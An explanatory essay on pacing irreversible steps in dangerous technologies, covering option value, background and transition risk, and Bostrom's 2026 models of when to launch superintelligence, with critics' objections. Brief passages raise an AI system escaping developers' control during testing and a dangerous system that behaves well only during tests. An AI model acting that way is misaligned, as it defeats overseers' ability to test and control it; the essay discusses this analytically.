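# Pacing Irreversible Steps Against Research and Defence for Dangerous Technologies

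## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Pacing is a way of governing dangerous technologies in which governments, laboratories and companies set different speeds for different parts of a technology's development, so that safeguards are ready before anyone takes an irreversible step. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost. Examples are releasing an organism that spreads by itself and losing control of an AI system. In one version of pacing, people move quickly on basic research, defences and warning indicators (measurements agreed on beforehand as signs of nearby danger), and slowly only where a mistake would be permanent. Much of the reasoning behind pacing comes from the environmental economics of the 1970s.

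Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a government deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, when nobody yet knows how much either use will be worth. The government can study the question first and still log the forest next year, but if it logs first, the study will come too late to help. The trees will not grow back within any period the government cares about.

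Every loss is literally irreversible because time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. An afternoon spent playing tennis, for example, can't be spent working instead. People usually call a loss irreversible when undoing it would be too difficult or expensive, which is a matter of degree. Effects can also fade without anyone acting to reverse them. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, therefore suggests asking how much of an effect would remain if the people behind it later changed their minds and acted accordingly. Permanent harm justifies special precautions only if it is also large. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions.

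### Where a step becomes irreversible

A technology moves roughly from basic research to contained testing, then limited use, then use at scale. Irreversible steps can occur at any of these stages, not only the last.

The spread of knowledge is the earliest irreversible step, because there is no practical way to recall a secret once many people share it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a nanotechnology scenario in which one leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. People had already drawn up designs for destructive self-copying devices and put them on the internet before the machine existed. Other laboratories will soon have their own assemblers, since most of the research behind the first one is in the open literature. Nobody has released anything yet, but the publications have already fixed much of what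 happens next.

Contained testing carries a different hazard because the technology could escape. An escape matters more if the technology can replicate. Bostrom contrasts ozone-destroying chemicals with devices that replicate in the wild. An imperfect ban on the chemicals may be good enough because the harm grows with the number of violations, but a single breach involving a self-replicating device could end everything.

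For the same reason, "limited use" can be a misleading label. Researchers can end a field trial of an ordinary crop by digging it up, but they may be unable to end a trial of a gene drive, a genetic change engineered to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring. If the organism spreads, the trial has become use at scale. An AI system could escape its developers' control during internal testing, before it has any customers. There may also be no single moment of launch, and an irreversible step that consists of many small ones can be hard to see. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concedes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might arrive through many small advances and deployments, and treats it as a single event only to keep the model simple.

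The last kind is political. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* defines existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential for desirable development, even if everyone survives. A regime that used a new technology to make itself impossible to remove could qualify. So could a world order that permanently froze technology. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "technological arrest" among the existential disasters. A ban keeps open the choice of whether to develop a technology only if it can later be lifted.

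### What waiting is worth

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". Henry developed the idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), the same year as Arrow and Fisher.

Suppose a step is worth +10 if the technology turns out benign and −100 if harmful, and the chance of harm is 5%. Doing nothing is worth zero. Suppose also that waiting shrinks every value by a tenth, so that +10 becomes +9 and −100 becomes −90.

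| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 | 8.55 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 90 | 4.05 |
| Wait, learn nothing, but cut the chance of harm to 2% | 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 90 | 7.02 |

Acting now is worth 4.5, which is more than zero, so a conventional cost-benefit analysis would approve it. But waiting is worth nearly twice as much if it reveals whether the technology is harmful, because the decision-maker then takes the step only if the technology is benign. If waiting reveals nothing, the decision-maker faces the same gamble slightly later and loses a little value from the delay. In the last row, which covers repair, nobody learns whether the technology is harmful, but somebody makes it safer in the meantime, which can also justify the delay. Without learning or repair,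 there is no reason to delay a step that is worth taking.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. Let θ stand for whatever is still unknown, B(1, θ) for the later benefit of having taken the step, and B(0, θ) for the later benefit of not having taken it. Then

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

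where E means the expected value. The left-hand term is the average result for someone who sees θ and then chooses. The right-hand term is the result for someone who has to choose on averages alone. A mathematical rule known as Jensen's inequality guarantees that the difference is never negative. It does not depend on any dislike of risk, so a decision-maker who cares only about averages should still value the option.

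In the example the difference is 8.55 − 4.05 = 4.5, which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. The pacing decision itself depends on the advantage of an informed delay over acting today, which is 8.55 − 4.5 = 4.05. Fisher treated the environmental economists' measure and the finance theorists' measure as formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separated them. One measures the value of learning given that people preserve the asset, and the other measures the net value of preserving it. The distinction matters in practice because learning can be valuable but not valuable enough to justify the delay.

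If waiting reveals for certain whether the step is harmful, it is still better than acting now even when the delay destroys half of every payoff. If the delay destroys only a tenth, as originally assumed, a test that never raises a false alarm needs to catch only a little more than one harmful case in ten. This is a fairly strong argument for patience, but it depends on the step being irreversible. If the actors could notice the harm and undo it, for a total loss of 10 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 9, which is better than waiting for perfect information. Option value therefore explains why trial and error, the right method for most technologies, is wrong for the few whose harm can't be undone.

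The example also assumes that somebody can learn the truth without taking the step. Surveyors can count the species in a redwood forest before anyone fells a tree. A laboratory can watch a modified organism in a cage, but its behaviour there may reveal little about what it would do in an ecosystem. If only full release reveals the danger, waiting is worth 4.05 for as long as it lasts, unless someone uses the time for repair.

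The size of option value outside invented examples remains unclear. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis that takes its title from environmental economists' name for the concept, calls its size an empirical question and finds only a handful of answers. Bulte and colleagues, who studied tropical forests in Costa Rica in 2002, found that uncertainty did justify more conservation, but that ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people in 2008 about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for giving up a year of learning equal to more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. These results differ widely and concern forests and a lake, so they don't support any particular number for gene drives or AI. The original proofs also cover only all-or-nothing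 choices. The case for delay needs further conditions when the decision is how much to do, as it usually is when a company is scaling up a technology.

### What waiting costs

The forest is also an easy case because it changes little while the government decides. By contrast, a government that postpones emission cuts avoids sinking money into equipment it may not need, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be permanent. The OECD chapter counts both the investment and the warming as irreversibilities, and Sunstein makes the wider point that they can arise whichever way a decision goes. Delaying a beneficial technology can also do permanent harm, since people die of diseases it might have cured and an opening for a treaty may close. "Avoid irreversible steps" is therefore not a usable rule by itself, because sometimes every available choice, including delay, has permanent effects.

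Writers on catastrophic risk distinguish two kinds of danger. Background risk, such as the chance of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, accumulates with each year of waiting. Transition risk is the danger of taking the irreversible step itself. Bostrom had earlier called these state risk and step risk, and the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term "transition risk" for the second. Delay usually lowers transition risk, because safety work continues, but it always adds background risk.

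McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly compares the risk removed by delaying superintelligence with the risk added by other hazards in the meantime. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, so a year's delay would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as these hazards add. But most background risk comes from war and engineered pandemics, and McAleese's rule is to stop delaying once a year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of risk from all sources together. The conclusion depends on his own estimates, which he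 calls very uncertain.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead assumes that transition risk shrinks by 10% of what remains each year, while background risk is 0.1% a year. At a transition risk of 20%, another year of work removes two percentage points of transition risk and adds about a tenth of a point of background risk. The yearly reduction gets smaller as transition risk falls, and it equals the added background risk when transition risk is near 1%. On these figures, someone who starts at 20% should wait almost thirty years. If background risk is 1% a year, the level at which waiting stops helping rises to about 9%, and the wait falls to seven or eight years. Two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can therefore disagree by decades about when to use it if they have different estimates of background risk.

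### Three meanings of "slower"

People who want a technology to go slower may want different things. Some care about the order of developments. It would be better, for example, if cheap desktop DNA printers arrived after reliable systems for screening what people print. People with this view hardly care how many years the printers take to arrive, only whether the screening comes first.

Others prefer many small steps to a few big jumps. Small steps give people more chances to notice problems, and more time to work on safety while it is roughly clear what form the technology will finally take. This approach may suit gene drives, since ecologists would want to observe a modest version for a long time before anyone tried an ambitious one.

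Some proposals simply call for taking the irreversible step later. For heritable editing of human genes, the argument is often that societies need time to develop norms and institutions, and nobody can list in advance everything they will need the time for. This is the least targeted kind of delay, but also the most robust, because it doesn't depend on having named the right safeguards beforehand.

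A later date often also helps with order and gradualness, which is probably why people conflate the three. But they can conflict. If computing hardware keeps improving while AI developers hold back, the pause creates an overhang, a stock of progress that developers can use all at once when the pause ends. The technology then arrives later but less gradually.

### What to slow

Most of this debate comes from one passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced what he called differential technological development. He proposed implementing dangerous technologies more slowly and beneficial ones faster, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In practice, this means putting defences in place before the means of attack become widely available.

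One objection is that feasible technologies get built whatever policymakers do. Bostrom largely accepts this, at least where there is money to be made. But he argued in 2014 that funding decisions can still change when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that all three matter. The overview *Differential technological development* reproduces his answer.

The definition leaves a good deal open. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that informed people disagree about which technologies count as protective, and that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate because it would help against nanotechnology. The definition's scope has also changed. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to slow the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, but his 2019 restatement refers to their "development", which includes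 much of the research.

There are now three competing positions on when to slow down. The first is to move fast on research, then pause briefly before full deployment, which is the irreversible step. Bostrom's motto for this, in a 2026 paper, is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The second is to restrain research as well. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, that nobody in AI was calling for regulation of basic research. That is no longer true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban that covers research into better AI algorithms, and in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 partly by slowing research, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The third is to move fast at every stage. One source for this position is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which Bostrom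 summarises. In the model, humanity can already build catastrophic technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety, so faster growth may shorten the dangerous period even if it raises the risk in the near term.

The invented example shows where these views differ. Waiting was worth 8.55 only because someone could learn the truth without taking the step, so its value depends on whether research can be kept separate from the danger it studies, and whether warning signs come early and clearly enough to change decisions. The result in the repair row depends on whether defences can be ready first. Someone also has to decide how long to wait and how fast to go afterwards, and the figure of a tenth for the loss from delay was an assumption. Arrow and Fisher's forest had one owner, but if several companies or countries can each take the step, one that waits may give up its own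 benefit and still suffer the harm when a rival goes ahead.

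## The case for fast research and a slow irreversible step

In the invented example, waiting was worthwhile only if people used the time to learn whether the technology was harmful or to make it safer. Supporters of fast research and a slow irreversible step conclude that research and defensive work should move quickly. Both lower transition risk, so slowing them along with everything else means a longer wait for the same amount of safety. During that wait, background risk accumulates and people die of diseases that the technology might have cured. The supporters would instead delay just before the irreversible step. They think delay adds the most safety then, because by that point researchers can examine the actual technology rather than guess about it.

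The most detailed defence of the position is the 2026 paper in which Bostrom coined "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease can put off the operation and hope for a better surgeon, but each day of waiting carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because people remain at risk if they don't build superintelligence, with about 170,000 dying every day.

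The paper is only about what would be best for people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, whereas an impersonal one also counts everyone who might be born later. Much of what follows depends on that choice.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. That is about 0.07% a year, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

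(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The cut-off depends more on the assumed size of the benefit than on anything about AI. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, for a total of 60, the cut-off would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is also artificial, since almost nobody who wants to avoid a 97% risk today is proposing to avoid it forever. When a critic objected to the figure online, Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that such a risk was acceptable, and pointed to his later models, which include considerations this one omits, most importantly time.

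### How long to wait

A simplified model, much barer than Bostrom's own, makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that a person faces a constant yearly hazard m of dying before the launch. A launch today would kill everyone with probability P0, and safety work shrinks that probability at a continuous rate s. If the launch happens after t years, the person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

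exp(−mt) × (1 − P0 exp(−st))

The first factor is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Let P be the risk that remains at a given moment. Waiting a little longer removes risk at the rate sP. It also exposes the person to ordinary death at the rate m, although this matters only in the proportion 1 − P of cases in which the launch would have gone well. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

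P = m / (m + s)

This is a special case of Binder's 2021 timing rule, which is to keep waiting as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing proportionally faster than background risk is reducing it. In the table, m is 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, and P0 is 50%.

| Rate of safety progress (s) | Remaining risk at which to launch | Wait in years | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
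|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 8.1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 7.5 | 74% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 | 90% |

The wait is longest at middling rates of progress because faster progress has two opposite effects. It makes a lower risk worth waiting for, which lengthens the wait, and it gets people to that lower risk sooner, which shortens it. At a rate of 0.02, even when the risk starts at 50%, safety work removes only about one percentage point in the first year. That doesn't make up for the deaths in the meantime, so waiting is pointless. At a rate of 1, three years of work removes nearly all the risk, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest wait, a little over nine years, occurs at a rate of about 0.08.

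The last column rises steadily even though the wait doesn't. A short optimal delay can therefore mean either that safety work is going very well or that it is going so badly that waiting for it is pointless.

Bostrom counts expected years of life instead of the chance of survival, so the years people live before the launch also have some value. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly hazards of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk, and r the continuous rate of safety progress. The expected remaining life from a launch at time t is

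E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

and the launch time that makes this largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The remaining risk at that moment is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is nearly the simplified rule because m₁ is so small. Some of Bostrom's results are below, with safety progress given as the percentage by which risk falls each year.

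| Safety progress | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% a year | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years (printed as 14.3) |
| 10% a year | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% a year | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

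For progress of 1% a year, the published table repeats the 80% figure in the 95% column, apparently by mistake. The paper's formula gives 31.4 years instead.

With progress of 1% a year, launching at once is best under the formula at any risk below 69%, because most people now alive would die before the odds improved much. A recommendation to launch at once at a risk of 50% therefore doesn't imply that 50% is low. Even when waiting is best, the wait ends before the step is safe. With progress of 10% a year, people should launch while there is still an almost 19% chance that everyone will die.

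The short delays depend on radical life extension, but not on exactly how radical it is. One online critic called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and argued that a million years would have produced "launch immediately" for nearly every setting. That would be true if the only choice were between launching now and never, but when the launch can be delayed and progress is 10% a year, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the acceptable risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Bostrom similarly argues that even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once at every level of risk, because a person has to survive the launch to reach that future. Lowering the 1,400-year figure matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 6.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would grow from 9.4 years to 19.5.

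Bostrom also varies what people care about. If they discount the future at 3% a year, they wait longer, because distant centuries of extra life matter less relative to the risk of dying soon. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, they prefer to launch sooner again. He then adds an aversion to gambling with one's lifespan, at a strength typical of health economics studies. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the row above it.

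| Assumptions (initial risk 50%) | Progress 1% a year | Progress 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life count equally | at once | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| With life after launch twice as good | at once | 6.7 years |
| With aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these adjustments don't overturn the basic pattern of modest delays. This seems right if safety progress is 10% a year or more, but much less convincing if progress is slow, because the best delay then ranges from zero to 29 years depending on assumptions about which reasonable people differ. With no progress and a 3% discount rate, the best choice ranges from launching at once to never launching. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk from superintelligence, so nobody knows which rate of progress applies. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate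 on the specific numbers.

### Pausing once the technology exists

The models so far assume a constant rate of safety progress, and they give no reason to hurry through one stage and linger in another. The next part of the paper gives that reason, and there Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build superintelligence, and safety researchers have to work with theories and weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when someone could launch it but chooses to wait.

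Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2. Researchers could run the real system under constraints, look for the ways it fails while slowly increasing its capabilities, build oversight into it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow down.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the original risk left at the end |
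|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 40% (31%) |
| 2d | unlimited | 2% | falls slowly from there |

Nearly half the risk disappears in the first 16 months, and removing the next eighth or so takes five years. The best plan is therefore usually a short pause. If superintelligence is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 9.4 months for 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 5 years for 95%.

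Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are especially common in Bostrom's results because parts 2a, 2b and 2c of his schedule end at those points. The length of the recommended pause therefore depends mostly on the schedule he chose. The schedule is plausible, as he argues, since engineers usually learn more from a working prototype than from speculating about one. But he offers no data on how large the burst of learning would be or how long it would last. He also assumes that researchers can keep the system under control while they study it, so that the danger begins only at launch.

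The case for "swift to harbor" applies when people can also shorten Phase 1. Suppose that superintelligence is 20 years away, that the initial risk is 50%, and that the risk falls by 5% a year. The best plan is to pause for 11 months at the end if people can't change the 20 years, but if they can, it is to skip Phase 1, build superintelligence now, and pause for 1.3 years.

On the paper's schedule, the fast plan leads to a launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone, while the slow plan brings the chance down to about 10%. The fast plan still gives someone alive today a better chance of survival, because the slow plan leaves more time to die of other causes. If that risk is 2.5% a year, the chance of living through the fast plan is about 72%, compared with 53% for the slow one. Someone whose main concern was humanity's survival would choose the slow plan, at least if other threats to humanity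 were small.

Bostrom acknowledges that the length of Phase 1 may not be easy to change, and it is hard to imagine anyone removing two decades of technical difficulty. He thinks the pause might be easier to change because company leaders or policymakers could deliberately choose it. He also argues that a small change to the pause makes more difference than an equally small change to Phase 1. This is probably the most useful part of the paper for readers who find the rest too speculative. Whatever the total delay, it should fall in the period when researchers learn fastest.

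In this model, the only safety cost of acceleration is losing the work people would have done in the skipped years. A real rush might also leave less time to build institutions and defences, or wear down the habits of caution that a pause requires. The people in charge also have to notice when they have reached Phase 2. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, which requires precise timing. Pausing too early wastes the delay on weaker systems and may discredit later pauses, but pausing too late is worse because the step is irreversible.

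The background hazard can also change when powerful AI appears. Near-superintelligent systems might help people make new biological weapons or provoke a major war, which would make waiting more dangerous. In one scenario, with superintelligence available today and an initial risk of 20%, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the yearly hazard doubled at the start of Phase 2. Better medicine would lower the hazard and lengthen the best pause. If the initial risk were 50% instead, and the hazard fell to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. It would grow to almost 15 years if people also discounted the future at half his usual rate. People who want a longer pause therefore have a good reason to support research on ageing.

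### Tests that change the date

All of these plans fix a launch date in advance, although people would presumably learn something about the system along the way. In his last model, Bostrom lets them act on what they learn. They don't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test the system each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails the test equals its current risk. After each result, they use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or continue.

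Before any testing, their average estimate of the risk is 50%. If they could run one test immediately, before any safety work, a pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The same test would barely help them distinguish between systems with similar risks, because a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. Bostrom describes the tests as better at identifying clearly terrible systems than at ranking the rest.

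The best plan is now a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible set of results. Its effect on timing varies between Bostrom's scenarios. The table compares the best policy with the best fixed pause. In all three scenarios, risk falls by 10% a year in part 2c and in Phase 1, if there is one.

| Years until superintelligence is possible | Average pause, without tests → with tests | Average risk at launch, without tests → with tests | Gain in value |
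|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 → 4.2 years | 15.4% → 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 1.5 → 3.0 years | 15.1% → 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 20 | 0.30 → 0.25 years | 4.2% → 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the first scenario, testing makes the average launch both earlier and riskier. This is because people without tests have to wait long enough to allow for the possibility that the system is terrible, whereas people with tests can launch early if the results are good and hold back if they are bad. Anyone who supports testing only to slow things down should therefore expect it to sometimes speed them up.

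The gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. A policy also helps only if the people in charge will obey it. If a company would launch after a failed test because it had already announced a date, the model with tests becomes equivalent to the model without them. The gains also depend on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones, which would not be true of a dangerous system that behaved well only during tests.

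### Counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects most strongly to the premise that only existing people count. He finds it especially surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier work on the vast number of possible future people helped to found longtermism, the view that their welfare should weigh heavily in decisions today. In Bostrom's 2026 models, extinction is bad only because it shortens the lives of those it kills, and the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards is given no weight.

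An online critic strengthened this point by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. If so, a 20% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 20% of people, provided that the rest get their long lives. Most people would regard the certain deaths as mass murder, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the 20% chance that everyone dies is worse, since it may leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom answered that some people care about inequality in outcomes as well as in chances, which would explain why killing a known fifth of the population seems worse than exposing everyone to the same odds. That may explain part of the reaction, but not why the comparison should leave out future generations.

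Bostrom's main reply was that the person-affecting view is only one part of his ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several views share influence. He thinks it useful to work out what follows from each view, and some of his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend far more on services for people now alive than on needs such as managing nuclear waste for later generations.

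This is a fair description of most government budgets, but his critics had an effective answer, which was that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Even a modest concern for the future changes the results a good deal. One critic rebuilt Bostrom's timing model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the purely self-interested plan is to launch after about 9 years, at a remaining risk of 32%. People willing to make that sacrifice could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%.

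Haggstrom also objects that the models measure how long and how well people alive today will live, but not what they want. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he doubts that they would answer 20%, or even 1%. Many would reject the question. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people might also want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. They can cancel out only among the living, because people in the future cannot want a faster launch for the sake of someone alive today.

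Some people think a life can be full, so that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but argues that it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but weaker evidence that they would gamble their remaining years on a chance of living for centuries, since most of the patients were unwilling to give up more than a little of the life they had.

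Other objections concern what the models leave out. The worst outcome in them is death, but a few critics feared something worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the superintelligence. In the models, every successful launch also gives everyone a long life, but the benefits might go mainly to the rich. If either possibility is serious, the best delay is longer. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. His argument depends on the assumption that the worst off would share in the results.

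Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only escape from ageing. They mentioned ordinary longevity research and cryonics, which preserves bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but pointed out that almost nobody signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which is another reason for any pause to come late. He models what would happen if mortality fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is, so his main results leave this possibility out.

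The surgery comparison is also weak because a surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had not agreed. Haggstrom thinks unanimous consent would be too much to ask, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. This objection would hold even if every number in the paper were correct, because patients may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen their lives.

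Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim here would be that humanity should rush, and the modest one that rushing follows from a premise Bostrom need not accept. Bostrom's title does mention existing people, and he writes in his conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a real pause could backfire. But the abstract puts the surgery comparison first and without any "if", and busy policymakers are likely to remember that slogan without its premise.

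### Very long delays

Changing the moral premise changes the length of the delay more than anything else in these models. In the simplified formula, it does so through a single number, m. For people who care only about their own survival, or that of others now alive, m is the yearly chance that an individual dies, about 2.5%. For people who care whether humanity survives, m is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe destroys it, which Binder put at 0.1% for illustration. The table starts from a 50% risk, as before.

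| Rate of safety progress (s) | Wait if m is 2.5% | Wait if m is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 118 years |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 65 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 39 years |
| 0.2 | 8 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years |

At a rate of 0.1, people concerned with humanity's survival should wait until the risk falls to about 1%, rather than 20%. Slow safety progress is a reason for them to be very patient, whereas in the earlier case it was a reason to give up and launch. The two groups give similar advice only when progress is very fast.

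Binder noticed that sharing safety research can increase the danger if it persuades an actor with more to fear, or with narrower concerns, to stop waiting. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, and on the same rule would launch once the risk fell to 9%. Suppose the risk is 15% and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 5%. The government then launches, although humanity as a whole would have done better to wait until the risk was 1%. This is a problem for the view that safety research should always go as fast as possible, though less of one if the government would have launched at 15% anyway.

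Even in Binder's model, humanity should not wait forever if background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. It would eventually be destroyed, so any gamble with some chance of ending that risk eventually becomes worth taking.

Bostrom made a much stronger case for delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the nearby galaxies, and observed that each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also acknowledged that speed matters much more to someone who counts only existing people, a perspective he takes up in his 2026 paper. He still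 cites the earlier result as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) turns this into a long-run plan. Humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. That requires quick work on defences and on institutions that can manage dangerous technologies. Then comes the "long reflection", a period in which people deliberate about what kind of future they want before making choices that would fix it permanently. Before each step that could lock in a large part of the future, they would need to be confident enough of the general direction, though they wouldn't have to settle every question in ethics. Altering human nature through genetic engineering might be such a step.

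This order fits the formula. Once background risk is close to zero, humanity loses almost nothing by waiting, and even a small reduction in the risk of a mistake can justify a long delay. Ord's plan is broadly like Bostrom's, moving fast at first and slowing down before the irreversible step, but the slow stage could last for generations. It also covers a danger that Bostrom's timing models leave out, where a technology works exactly as its makers intended and people later realise that they intended the wrong thing.

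A delay on that scale may be difficult to end. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Rational people could also keep delaying if those in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work, and their successors then felt the same way. In Bostrom's own models, if the hazard is constant, the launch date gets closer every year, because the acceptable level of risk stays the same while safety work lowers the actual risk. One critic thought that someone who reran the models each year would always get the same advice to wait a few more years, but that would happen only if the acceptable level of risk changed or safety progress stopped.

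The harder question for Ord's plan is how humanity reaches security. Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide much of it by countering new weapons and helping to prevent wars. If he is right that nothing else would be enough, humanity has to build superintelligence, the most dangerous irreversible step, before the long reflection can begin and while background risk is still high.

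## The case for restraint on research as well

Bostrom's plan works only if people can approach a dangerous technology quickly and still stop before the last step. Supporters of restraint on research doubt that this is possible. They think that by the time anyone is ready to launch, researchers will already have spread the knowledge others need to go ahead, which is itself irreversible.

### Relinquishment

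Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*. In the twentieth century, anyone who wanted a nuclear bomb needed materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither. He thought someone with the right knowledge could make a thing that copied itself, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

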